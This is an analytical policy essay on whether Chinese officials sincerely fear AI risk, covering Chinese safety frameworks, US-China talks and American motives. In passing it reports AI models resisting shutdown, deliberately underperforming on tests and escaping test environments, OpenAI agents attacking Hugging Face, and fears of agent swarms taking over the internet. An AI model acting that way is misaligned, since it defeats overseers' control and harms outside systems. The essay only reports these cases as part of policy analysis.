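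The ambiguity could cause trouble in negotiations. According to *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, a column in the Korean outlet OhmyNews, Framework 3.0 lists foreign export controls that cut off supplies among AI's inherent risks. An American who proposes talks on AI safety is probably thinking of runaway models or terrorists. A Chinese counterpart could reply in good faith that American chip controls are an AI *anquan* problem too.

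### What officials write for readers at home

Chinese documents written for a domestic audience also discuss AI risk, which suggests that Chinese officials don't raise the subject only to impress foreigners. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents, including regulations, company reports and technical papers. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each country told its domestic audience. They found at least moderate overlap between the two countries on every major category of risk except privacy.

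This is decent evidence against the idea that the concern is meant only for foreign audiences. It is weaker evidence that the two countries fear the same catastrophes, because the areas of strongest agreement included some that hardly any regulator would oppose, such as telling users how a system works. The researchers also collected the documents in April 2024, before AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, became common.

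Three Chinese texts from September 2026 are more recent. On 1 September Wang Lihong, a senior official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, gave state television a list of five AI risks. TMTPost's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reported the list. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, published a list of six risks in the regulator's magazine. JRJ's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026) reproduced it at length. The table gives both lists in their original order.

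| | Wang Lihong, internet regulator | Chen Yixin, Minister of State Security |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Flaws built into the technology, which make it unreliable | Hostile forces who use AI to threaten political, institutional and ideological security |
| 2 | Leaps in capability, with signs of "extreme loss of control" | Faster and more automated cyberattacks |
| 3 | New kinds of AI product, which bring new risks | Espionage and leaks of data |
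| 4 | Misuse that harms social order and ethics | Countries that monopolise AI technology and restrict others |
| 5 | Technological hegemony | Strain on laws and social governance |
| 6 | | A transformation of warfare |

Chen's ministry runs China's intelligence services and secret police. In the first part of his essay, he described enemies using faked videos, AI-written text and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He considered the problem urgent because more than 500 million people in China were using AI products by June 2026. None of his six headings is loss of control. He came closest under the fifth, where he mentioned opaque algorithms and the difficulty of deciding who is responsible when a system acts automatically. Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) concluded that Chen saw the risks mainly in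 terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of the cyberattacks to come. He did not claim that anyone had used them against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*), and he did not discuss China's own use of AI for hacking.

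Chen's remedies began with the Party's overall leadership, according to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao's *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险*. He also wanted a platform to monitor AI risks, new laws, and more research into AI chips and software. So part of his answer to AI's dangers is for China to get better at making AI. A minister who mainly feared what foreigners would do with AI would probably support this more readily than one who feared the technology itself.

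Beijing raises political security with foreigners as well as with its own people. The state newspaper China Daily printed Chen's warning about it for foreign readers three days later, in *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The reporter left out the names of the two American models and kept nearly everything else. MIRI's compilation, updated on 13 October, did not include Chen's essay, so an American who relied on it would have missed the most detailed recent statement by a Chinese security official.

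### Framework 3.0

Regulators released the AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 on 14 September, one day after Chen's essay, and treated loss of control much more seriously than he had. In the preface, TC260 wrote that AI was already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. It warned that the speed and direction of AI might go beyond what people can foresee and control, and called for attention and vigilance. One of the framework's five principles is about preventing loss of control. According to MIRI, TC260 also listed disobedience and deception among the risks of AI models, and discussed industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, deliberately did badly on tests, or broke out of the closed environments where developers were testing them.

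American AI safety researchers have the same fears, and in some cases give the same examples. A dove could fairly cite these fears as evidence that Chinese officials understand the problem. But the drafters also called promoting innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务), in the same sentence that gave development and *anquan* equal weight. OhmyNews adds that the list of risks includes "cognitive warfare" and threats to the state's ideology, alongside the catastrophes that worry Americans.

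TC260 also knew that foreigners would read the framework. It published Chinese and English texts together, and Xinhua's official notice, *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), presented the series as a way of carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Chen's essay is better evidence of how officials talk among themselves, though it comes from one ministry with its own concerns.

CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) told Chinese viewers that the framework was guidance and not a binding law. Wen Yuheng, a law professor interviewed on the programme, said regulators could still use it as a standard for judging companies. He said the first version, from 2024, covered flaws in AI and dangers in its use, and the second added wider effects on jobs and ethics. The third, he explained, gives AI agents and robots separate entries because what an agent does on a network can now cause harm in the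 physical world.

### Rules, research and adoption

Chinese law goes further than the framework. Developers must register most new public AI models with the government and run a series of tests on them before release. The law also requires developers to label AI-generated content and limits how humanlike a chatbot can be.

Chinese companies spend time and money complying with these rules, but the rules are weak evidence that Chinese leaders fear losing control of AI. A government that cared only about censorship would also test chatbots before the public could use them.

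The newer rules on agents are more informative. Outlook India's *AI 'Breaking Loose'* reports that in May 2026 the internet regulator, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that named "operational loss of control" as a risk. The policy requires developers to get better at detecting, blocking and reversing improper behaviour by agents, and says users should keep the final say over decisions. Officials have also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Brian Tse, who runs the research group Concordia AI, said would be the first in the world. Most of these measures would be of little use for censorship, but they could also reflect ordinary regulatory concerns, such as agents leaking bank details, and none of them limits how capable a model can be.

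Concordia AI, which is based in Beijing and Singapore, also counts what researchers and companies do. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* gives two of its figures:

- The number of papers that Chinese researchers published each month on the safety of the most advanced AI was roughly 60% higher in April 2026 than in June 2025.
- Only five of China's 10 leading developers published safety test results with any of their releases over the past year.

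The growth in safety papers is hard to interpret without knowing how fast Chinese AI research grew as a whole. If all AI papers also rose by 60%, safety's share of the research would be unchanged. The papers also reflect the concerns of scientists, who may worry more than their government does. The company figure is less encouraging than it looks, because a developer would count among the five even if it published results for only one of its models. The other five may have tested their models without publishing the results, so an American official trying to judge whether they take precautions would have no results to examine.

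China also has a counterpart to the AI safety institutes that several Western governments have set up, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which leading scientists and policy experts launched in February 2025. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the launch a pivotal moment for the country's governance of advanced AI. The association's leaders include the computer scientist Andrew Yao, who has warned that sufficiently intelligent models "will deceive people", and Yi Zeng, who told the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes the association as a coalition of existing organisations with limited resources. The government avoided choosing among rival institutions, so it gave no single body the job. We can infer from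 Yao and Zeng's senior positions that officials tolerate their views and perhaps listen to them, but not that officials agree with them.

Meanwhile, the government is pushing AI into as much of the economy as it can. In Shanghai, Xi praised the AI Plus Initiative, the national programme for spreading AI through Chinese industry and daily life, and valued the core businesses of the "smart economy" at no less than 1 trillion yuan. Like Zhang, who compared AI to a runaway horse, Xi described it as a horse, but he wanted the "fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability".

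Better control may speed up the use of AI, since a company might deploy agents sooner if it trusts them not to delete its files. But control and speed conflict when a safety test delays a product, or when the more capable model is harder to control. Guo, the foreign ministry spokesman, said that China puts equal emphasis on development and security, which leaves open what officials would do when the two conflict.

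### Different worries

Kyle Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, tries to explain the pattern. American laboratories expect AI to speed up its own development soon, and some of their leaders fear that people will lose control of the process. Chinese laboratories also work on recursive self-improvement, but they have less computing power and have progressed more slowly, so they think take-off is far away. Chan believes that Chinese policymakers share this outlook. They therefore concentrate on securing supplies and spreading AI through the economy, and they most fear political and social trouble, from fake videos of leaders to a mass movement that could bring down the Party.

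On this account, China is close to what we have called an unconcerned state, at least about the danger that most alarms American developers. Chan asks why China would agree to slow down to avoid a crisis it does not expect.

He sees two exceptions. Chinese officials have become worried about cyberattacks, especially since Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026. An American company's experimental tool for breaking into accounts on WeChat, a messaging service with 1.4 billion users, added to their worry. They have also begun to worry about runaway AI. In July OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, and Chinese state media covered the story widely. Wang Lihong called for vigilance against models that escape their test environments and attack outside systems. Both worries followed specific events, which mostly involved American models.

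Chan's evidence for the lack of deeper fear is weaker. He observes that China's political leaders and the founders of its AI companies do not warn about human extinction as Sam Altman once did. But people in China cannot speak as freely as Altman. *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* (Yaqiu Wang, 2026) says the Chinese debate is quiet because of "control, not consent". A founder who thought his product might kill everyone would have good reason not to say so in public while his government was promoting AI everywhere, so the founders' silence may reflect censorship more than their beliefs.

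TC260's preface, published four days before Chan's article, also complicates his claim that existential risk is not central to Chinese policymaking. The claim is probably still true, since a single preface does not establish policy. But the preface describes self-improving AI as a trend that is already visible, so someone in the Chinese system thinks the take-off is near enough to write about.

Tse thinks American and Chinese experts "largely agree on AI risks" but frame and rank them differently. This fits the September texts better than the idea that China is either as frightened of AI as Anthropic is or not frightened at all. It also fits the comments that Chinese scholars published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, which Concordia AI collected in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought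 a sweeping agreement was unrealistic and suggested narrow work on shared risks, such as a way for the two governments to tell each other about AI accidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, who like Xiao does not speak for the government, accepted loss of control as a subject for talks but warned that China would not let the United States alone define the rules.

Chan recommends that the two governments acknowledge how each sees the risks before they debate a global slowdown. His explanation also has an implication for American policy that he does not draw. If Chinese leaders are calm because their laboratories lack computing power, then the chip controls that preserve the American lead also help keep those leaders calm, and may make Beijing slower to see its own reasons to hold back.

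## Is China's cooperative language on AI a deception?

Suppose a Chinese negotiator tells an American one that AI must stay under human control, and offers a six-month pause in training agents that attack computer networks. The American has to work out why he is offering it. There are at least four explanations, and China would behave differently under each:

1. Deception. Chinese leaders do not mean to hold back, and talk about safety to gain time or technology. China would secretly go on training during the pause.
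2. Bargaining. Chinese leaders mainly want something else, such as chips or recognition as America's equal. China would put a price on the pause.
3. Different priorities. Chinese leaders sincerely fear some AI dangers, but not the ones Americans fear most. China might accept a pause on cyberattack agents and see no point in a pause on self-improving AI.
4. Sincerity while behind. Chinese leaders fear the danger, but would set the fear aside if they had a chance to lead. China would keep to the pause today and break a similar one in the year it drew level.

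Only the first is a deception in the ordinary sense. A government that openly asks for chips in return for safety is bargaining, and one that changes its mind once it catches up has a commitment problem. American hawks often treat the three as the same because all are reasons to doubt an agreement, but they call for different remedies. For example, a concession can settle a bargain but would only strengthen a deceiver.

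### McGuire's case

McGuire, the former Biden official who favours pressure on China, expects Beijing to negotiate in bad faith. He grants that the two countries share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists build a biological weapon, but he thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States. He puts the gap at eight months. As long as Chinese leaders believe they can close it, he argues, any limit on Chinese AI would take away their chance to catch up, so they treat safety talks as a way to get American technology. His main evidence is the only official dialogue so far, in Geneva in 2024. He says the United States sent technical experts to describe shared dangers, and China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

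Second, McGuire expects Beijing to see any limit on its AI the way leading strategists in China's military see arms control. They have called arms control a "struggle" that great powers use to protect their advantages, and have argued that Soviet concessions to the United States weakened the Soviet Union and contributed to its decline. McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. American and Soviet negotiators had achieved nothing of substance before the crisis, and nine months after it their governments signed agreements on a hotline and a partial nuclear test ban. Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University in Shanghai, partly agrees, telling Hindustan Times that concrete joint steps on AI "might also need some accident or crisis".

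McGuire proposes that the two governments talk only about safety, with export controls off the agenda, while Washington closes the loopholes that let Chinese companies buy, rent and smuggle advanced chips. He rejects loosening the controls in the hope that a stronger China would behave well. He thinks his plan could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and that a frightened China would then accept limits on its own AI in exchange for limits on American AI. He argues that China would keep its word because superior American models would help Washington catch and punish cheating.

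Most of this describes bargaining. The Chinese negotiators McGuire describes say openly that they want chips. His argument for pressure therefore assumes only that Xi wants to catch up more than he wants safety, not that Xi is lying about human control.

Two steps in McGuire's argument are weak. He says that nobody could verify an agreement today, but also that China would fear detection once the American lead had grown. Both can be true only if better AI makes cheating much easier to detect, and he does not explain how a better model would find a hidden training run. He also assumes that China would be more willing to make a deal if it were further behind. But Hindustan Times reports that China has long resisted negotiating with the United States in areas where it thinks it lags. One unnamed adviser to the Chinese government told the newspaper that Beijing may no longer need to link AI talks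 to chips, because Chinese laboratories have released so many impressive models since April. If he is right, China has become more open to talks as it has grown more confident.

Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, criticises those who think progress will come only when China is desperate in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* (2026). But in an earlier article, *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), he, like McGuire, rejected any deal that traded chips for safety and wanted a narrow conversation about extreme risks. The two disagree mainly about whether that conversation can achieve anything before pressure on China works.

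### What happened in Geneva?

Biden and Xi agreed to hold AI talks when they met in Woodside, California, in November 2023, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The day before the Geneva meeting, Capelouto (2024) reported in *US and China's AI talks likely won't result in any deals* that experts and officials had low expectations.

Four people who attended U.S.-China talks on AI told the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that the Chinese side dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, said in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that his Chinese counterparts were courteous and professional but "decided to play for geopolitical advantage".

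McGuire's remark that China sent diplomats is incomplete. The White House (2024) also listed officials from China's science and industry ministries, economic planning agency and internet regulator. We don't know how much those officials knew about AI or whether they spoke. But a diplomat, Yang Tao, led the delegation and co-chaired the meeting. He headed the foreign ministry's North America department. The newsletter Geopolitechs noted that the ministry's arms control department handles China's negotiations on global AI governance, and concluded that Beijing treated the meeting as part of its relations with Washington, with AI safety secondary.

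A Chinese official could reasonably have seen the talks as a meeting in which American officials raised their own complaints and refused to discuss China's. Before the meeting, an American official told reporters that the delegation would raise China's uses of AI but would not negotiate over policies to protect technology, according to the South China Morning Post (2024). The Diplomat reported that on the day of the talks, Biden announced new tariffs on Chinese goods, including a fourfold increase in the duty on electric cars.

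Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, gave the Los Angeles Times two explanations for China's conduct. He said that Chinese officials see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", and that they were less convinced that AI would soon match people at most tasks, so loss of control seemed abstract to them. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at Biden's State Department and attended the talks, doubts that they were so indifferent. He said Chinese technologists follow American AI closely, and some complain openly that they lack the computing power to keep up.

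The Geneva talks support the bargaining explanation most strongly, because the Chinese delegation asked for relief from export controls. They also give some support to the explanation that China has different priorities. They are evidence against deception, at least the kind in which China pretends to care about safety. A delegation that was pretending would have expressed alarm about runaway AI and proposed a working group to study it. This would have been easy, but the Chinese delegation didn't do it. If Remler is right, the delegation may have concealed an interest in the most advanced AI, but not a lack of concern about its dangers.

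The talks also led to a limited agreement in Peru in November 2024, when the two presidents agreed that people, not AI, would control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Sullivan called this "a breaking of the seal". McGuire thinks it was sensible but unlikely to lead to further agreements, because he cannot think of another military use of AI that both governments would give up. The promise is little evidence of either side's sincerity, since even a government with bad intentions would not want a computer to start a nuclear war.

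Both governments may also have gone to Geneva partly to impress other countries. Karman Lucero wrote in Project Syndicate that China and the United States each want the rest of the world to see them talking. This would explain why China used its official account of the meeting to recommend the United Nations as the main place to set AI rules, a position that appeals to developing countries.

### The claim of a hundred-year plan

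The suspicion that China hides its aims is much older than the AI competition. In *The Hundred-Year Marathon* (2015), Michael Pillsbury, a former Pentagon official, argued that Chinese hardliners had followed a secret plan since 1949 to replace the United States as the leading power by 2049. He wrote that they hid the plan by appearing weak and friendly so that Americans would help them.

Rush Doshi, who later worked on China in the Biden White House, made a more careful argument in *The Long Game* (2021). He used Communist Party texts to trace three stages of Chinese strategy. After the Cold War, China quietly tried to blunt American power. After the 2008 financial crisis, it built up its own influence in Asia, and from about 2017 it sought influence worldwide. Deng Xiaoping's advice to *taoguang yanghui* (韬光养晦), often translated as "hide your capabilities and bide your time", is important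 to both books.

In *The Devil Is in the Footnotes* (2018), Jude Blanchette, an American specialist on Chinese politics, found that many of Pillsbury's sources did not support his claims. Other scholars think Deng's phrase means something closer to keeping a low profile, which a weak state might do without having a plan for later. Doshi's evidence is harder to dismiss because the texts are the Party's own. But his stages begin with the collapse of the Soviet Union, the financial crisis, and the political upheavals of 2016 in Britain and the United States, so China may have been reacting to foreign events as much as carrying out a plan. David Kang, Jackie Wong and Zenobia Chan went further in *What Does China Want?* (2025), arguing from a large collection of Chinese speeches and articles that Beijing's aims are limited and mostly concern its borders and the Party's hold on power.

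Even if Doshi is right that China wants to displace the United States, that would not settle whether China's talk about AI safety is sincere. A government that wanted to lead the world could still fear a technology that nobody could control. China has also been open about its ambition in AI. In 2017 its government published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

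### The allegations of 2026

On 8 September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published their advisory on distillation, which named six Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). The agencies said that since at least late 2024 the companies had sent American models millions of requests and collected billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write. They had done so through pools of paid accounts and a grey market of intermediaries called "transfer stations", which disguised the country the requests came from.

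The agencies said the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness". This went further than a White House memo in April, which did not accuse Beijing of endorsing the practice, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the agencies did not say that Beijing ordered it. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and accused Washington of "anxiety and double standards", according to Associated Press' *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said Chinese AI was the product of "high-level technological self-reliance".

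If the advisory is accurate, the companies deceived their American suppliers, and Mao's statement was at best misleading. Both are reasons to be wary of what China says about where its AI comes from. But a company that trails its competitors has a motive to copy them whether or not its government fears runaway AI. Just Security argues that the United States should act to keep copied capabilities away from China's military and intelligence services, which is a concern about rivalry.

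In the April memo, the White House said that those who copied the models deliberately removed the safety protections built into them. A government worried about criminals misusing AI would presumably object. If Beijing knew and did nothing, its concern about misuse is probably weaker than its officials claim, or at least weaker than its wish to catch up.

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic reported that people in China had used its Claude models for military work. One of them built software for suppressing air defences and at one point gave it 12 targets in Taiwan, according to The Straits Times' *Weapons, spying and cyber operations*. Another prepared a proposal of more than 200 pages for an anti-torpedo system for the Chinese navy. Anthropic linked the first user to research institutions that included the military's Academy of Military Sciences. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers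 and tech giants caught using Claude* pointed out that Anthropic did not say outright that the Chinese military had used Claude. China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the report and opposed smears against the country.

Anthropic can see its own accounts, so its evidence is better than an outsider's. But it competes with the Chinese companies and wants tighter controls on them, so it has an interest in how readers interpret that evidence. Even if every detail is correct, these users were doing ordinary military engineering, and Xi's promise to keep AI under human control does not rule out using it in air defence. The cases are good evidence that China is preparing for a possible war over Taiwan, but they don't help much in judging whether it fears losing control of AI.

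The last charge is that China sends spies to track-two talks, where academics and former officials meet without negotiating for their governments. Hindustan Times attributes the charge to American officials but doesn't name them or give any evidence. It could well be true, but both sides go to such meetings partly to learn about the other. Chow (2026) reported in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials recommend official talks because the talks would reveal China's advances and vulnerabilities.

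Track-two talks can be useful even if one of the participants is a spy. DefenseScoop (2024) described an exercise at one such set of talks in which participants imagined that a faulty algorithm had killed a member of the other country's military. They realised that nobody on the other side would believe it was an accident, and an official called this "a big eye-opener for the Chinese". A Chinese intelligence officer in the room would have reported that lesson back home as readily as a professor would, and perhaps to more powerful people.

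### How far should the evidence move an estimate?

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. Here, Chinese leaders count as sincere if they fear AI enough to accept real limits on their own AI to reduce the danger, even if they rank the dangers differently from Americans. Suppose an American official starts with a 0.3 probability that they are sincere. This number and the others below are invented for illustration.

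First, Xi gives a speech about keeping AI under human control. A sincere leader would very probably give it, say with probability 0.9. But an insincere one would probably give it too, with probability 0.8, because it costs nothing and pleases foreign audiences. The official's new estimate is

0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) = 0.27 / 0.83 ≈ 0.33.

Now suppose instead that Beijing holds back a leading Chinese model for six months because it failed a safety test. A sincere government might do this with probability 0.5, and an insincere one with probability 0.1. The new estimate is

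0.3 × 0.5 / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.15 / 0.22 ≈ 0.68.

The official would need 14 independent speeches to move her estimate as far as this one act. She will not get them, because Chinese officials repeat Xi's phrases, which makes their speeches far from independent.

The same calculation applies to evidence of bad faith. Suppose Chinese companies would distil American models with probability 0.9 if their government were insincere, and 0.8 if it were sincere. The advisory should then lower the official's estimate that the government is sincere from 0.3 to about 0.28. A hawk might reply that a sincere government would have stopped companies from stripping out the safeguards, and put the second probability at 0.5, which would lower the estimate to 0.19. Most of the argument about the allegations is about this second probability, and it would go better if both sides stated their estimates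 of it.

Delaying the AI model is weaker evidence of sincerity if an insincere government could gain a great deal by being trusted, as with the first steps in Kydd's model. If an insincere government would delay the AI model with probability 0.3 rather than 0.1, the official should raise her estimate of the probability that the government is sincere only to 0.42.

### Claims that no evidence could refute

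Some versions of the deception claim give the official no way to calculate how likely deception is. The pessimists Yoder described dismiss friendly Chinese acts, but one version goes further and counts those acts as evidence of a trick. This breaks the rules of probability. If a speech about safety makes deception more likely, then silence about safety must make it less likely. Someone who thinks Xi's Shanghai speech was proof of deceit should have been reassured if Xi had mocked the danger of AI instead, but presumably nobody would have been.

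A second version is that China has a secret programme to build the most advanced AI, and that the lack of evidence shows how well China has hidden it. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology at the Carnegie Endowment, described the American worry to the Los Angeles Times as "an AGI program hidden in the mountains". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) This claim can be tested once someone says how many chips the programme would need, because very large numbers of chips, and the electricity to run them, are hard to hide.

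A third view is that China will keep every promise until it is strong enough to break them all. This is the extreme form of the idea that China is sincere only while it is behind, and it may be true. But, as with any rising state, good conduct before that point is not evidence for or against it. Anyone who believes it needs other evidence, such as how other rising powers have behaved. Doves can make the same kind of mistake by explaining every hostile Chinese act as a response to American pressure.

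### Observations that would separate the explanations

The table shows what each explanation leads us to expect in four situations.

| | Deception | Bargaining | Different priorities | Sincerity while behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington rules out any deal on chips | Talks continue if they buy time | Talks stall | Talks continue on cyberattacks and misuse | Talks continue |
| Washington asks to inspect a large data centre | China refuses or delays | China names a price | China agrees if the inspection concerns a danger it fears | China agrees, perhaps reluctantly |
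| A leading Chinese model fails a serious safety test | Regulators keep it quiet | Regulators act if foreigners will reward it | Regulators delay it over cyberattacks, less readily over loss of control | Regulators delay it |
| China draws level with the United States | China drops its promises | China asks for better terms | China keeps the promises that suit its fears | China drops its promises |

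These are only tendencies, since a security-seeking China might also refuse an inspection because it feared American spies. China's approach to safety at home is the most useful test because it requires no agreement with Washington. Center told WVIA that more Chinese researchers now take these risks seriously, and Singer reports that the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks gave results similar to Anthropic's. Those changes are among scientists, however. There would be stronger evidence about the government if regulators held back a popular model that had failed such a test, particularly if they did so without telling foreigners.

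The two explanations that are hardest to tell apart are that China has different priorities and that it is sincere only while it is behind. The clearest difference between them would appear only once China caught up, when it may be too late to act. American negotiators could look for an earlier sign by proposing inspections that would still work if China were ahead. A government that planned to abandon the agreement once it led would have a reason to resist such inspections and to prefer commitments it could easily withdraw from.

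## How do Chinese officials and analysts read American intentions?

Many Chinese officials and analysts suspect that Americans who warn about the dangers of AI really want to contain China, or stop it from becoming strong enough to challenge the United States. This suspicion is older than the debate about AI safety. Xi told political advisers in March 2023 that Western countries led by the United States had pursued "all-round containment, encirclement and suppression" of China. In February 2025 Vice President J.D. Vance warned other countries that they would never benefit from partnering with "authoritarian regimes" on AI. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed drawing ideological lines and stretching the concept of national security, according to Trend's *Čína sa ohradila voči politizácii technológií a obchodu*.

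In the strong version of this suspicion, American talk of safety is a pretext. Americans do not much fear AI, so they will ask others to hold back while giving up nothing themselves. In the mild version, Americans do fear AI but want to deal with the danger in a way that keeps China behind. They would accept limits on their own AI as long as China could not use the delay to catch up.

### Amodei's proposal

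On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that let Chinese readers test both versions (Amodei, 2026). He wanted AI companies to slow down because he was worried that AI increasingly helps to build its own successors. He also feared that within six to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two would give developers time to make their models safer.

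He proposed that each company give outside evaluators access like that of employees, so they could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else.

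In the same essay, Amodei asked Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking tools out of China, and to act against smugglers and against Chinese companies that use data centres in other countries (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He also wanted better protection against model theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

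Amodei sees the slowdown and the controls as parts of one plan. In a second essay on 30 November, he argued that tighter controls would preserve the American lead and so give companies time to be careful, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). An American company a year ahead of its Chinese competitors can stop for two months to fix a model, but one only a month ahead could lose its lead by doing so. Amodei had told ChinaTalk in 2025 that export controls and his worries about a race "aren't really opposed".

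### The reaction in Beijing

On 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun responded to a question about the essay by saying that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance", according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). The state-run Global Times had been harsher the day before, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook" for AI, "packed with containment provisions targeting China".

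The newspaper said Amodei's true agenda was to hold back Chinese AI, protect an American monopoly and exclude China from governing the technology, according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. It added that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. The editorial writers thus used the danger to argue for giving China a larger role, rather than dismissing it.

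Amodei had been open about wanting to keep China behind. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and that companies could slow down without sacrificing the American lead. He and his company, Anthropic, had said similar things for almost two years. In January 2025 Amodei said the purpose of export controls was "keeping democratic nations at the forefront of AI development". Chhabra (2025), speaking for Anthropic, told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most important controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap.

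Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's frankness may make cooperation harder. A freelance policy adviser argued in a reader's letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), that China was unlikely to negotiate after Amodei called it "authoritarian" and "militarily existential". The adviser cited a study in which negative descriptions of adversaries made the public less willing to cooperate with them against common threats, but acknowledged that the study did not cover leaders.

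### Is the fear of AI a pretext?

Amodei would have little reason to slow his own company down if he were only pretending to fear AI, yet Anthropic has postponed the start of training for its next leading model from November to January. The delay of at least six weeks is about a fifth of the seven months by which Chinese models trail on average. InfoCom reports that the company is also moving more than 100 additional technical employees to safety and security work.

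These measures count against the strong version of the Chinese suspicion, though not decisively. One purpose of the delay was to protect the model from theft, which is partly a precaution against China. Anthropic also plans to wait only 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

Amodei might also have a commercial motive. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to go public. A slowdown that applied to everyone could protect its lead over OpenAI as well as DeepSeek. If that was the motive, Beijing has mistaken a company's interest for a national strategy.

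Amodei does not speak for the American government either. The day after he published the essay, Trump dismissed calls for a slowdown and blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerating the danger. Trump also cites the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules at home. One would expect him to talk more about AI safety if Washington were using it as a pretext for containing China.

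The mild version of the suspicion fits Amodei's plan much better. He fears AI and wants China to stay behind while American companies deal with the danger. He repeated this on 30 November, writing that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, 2026).

The plan also makes an American slowdown less reassuring. Suppose Chinese models are seven months behind and American laboratories slow down by four months. If Chinese laboratories kept up their pace, the lead would shrink to three months. A United States that cared only about staying ahead would avoid that risk, so slowing down would be evidence that it cared about something else too. But if tighter chip controls also set Chinese laboratories back by four months, the lead would stay at seven months, and even a United States that wanted to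 dominate China could slow down without losing ground.

### Export controls as a signal

The Commerce Department has usually given military reasons for its export controls. In October 2022 it restricted advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, citing Chinese weapons and human rights abuses, according to Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls To Limit The Development And Production*. A year later it tightened the rules, citing "the next generation of advanced weapon systems" and military AI, according to Mondaq's *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition Of Semiconductor Equipment* (2023).

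A security-seeking United States might well have done the same, because it would worry about Chinese weapons and could not easily tell which buyers would share their chips with the military. This worry is reasonable, given the Chinese users whom Anthropic linked to military work. Chinese organisations react to American technology in much the same way. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) says that Alibaba banned its employees from using Claude after China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in the model.

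Beijing has better evidence in American officials' statements about how far the controls should go. Shortly before the 2022 rules, Biden's adviser Jake Sullivan said it was no longer enough to stay "a couple of generations ahead" of competitors, and that in technologies such as advanced chips the United States had to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". Unlike a fixed lead, that goal always gives the United States a reason to restrict more.

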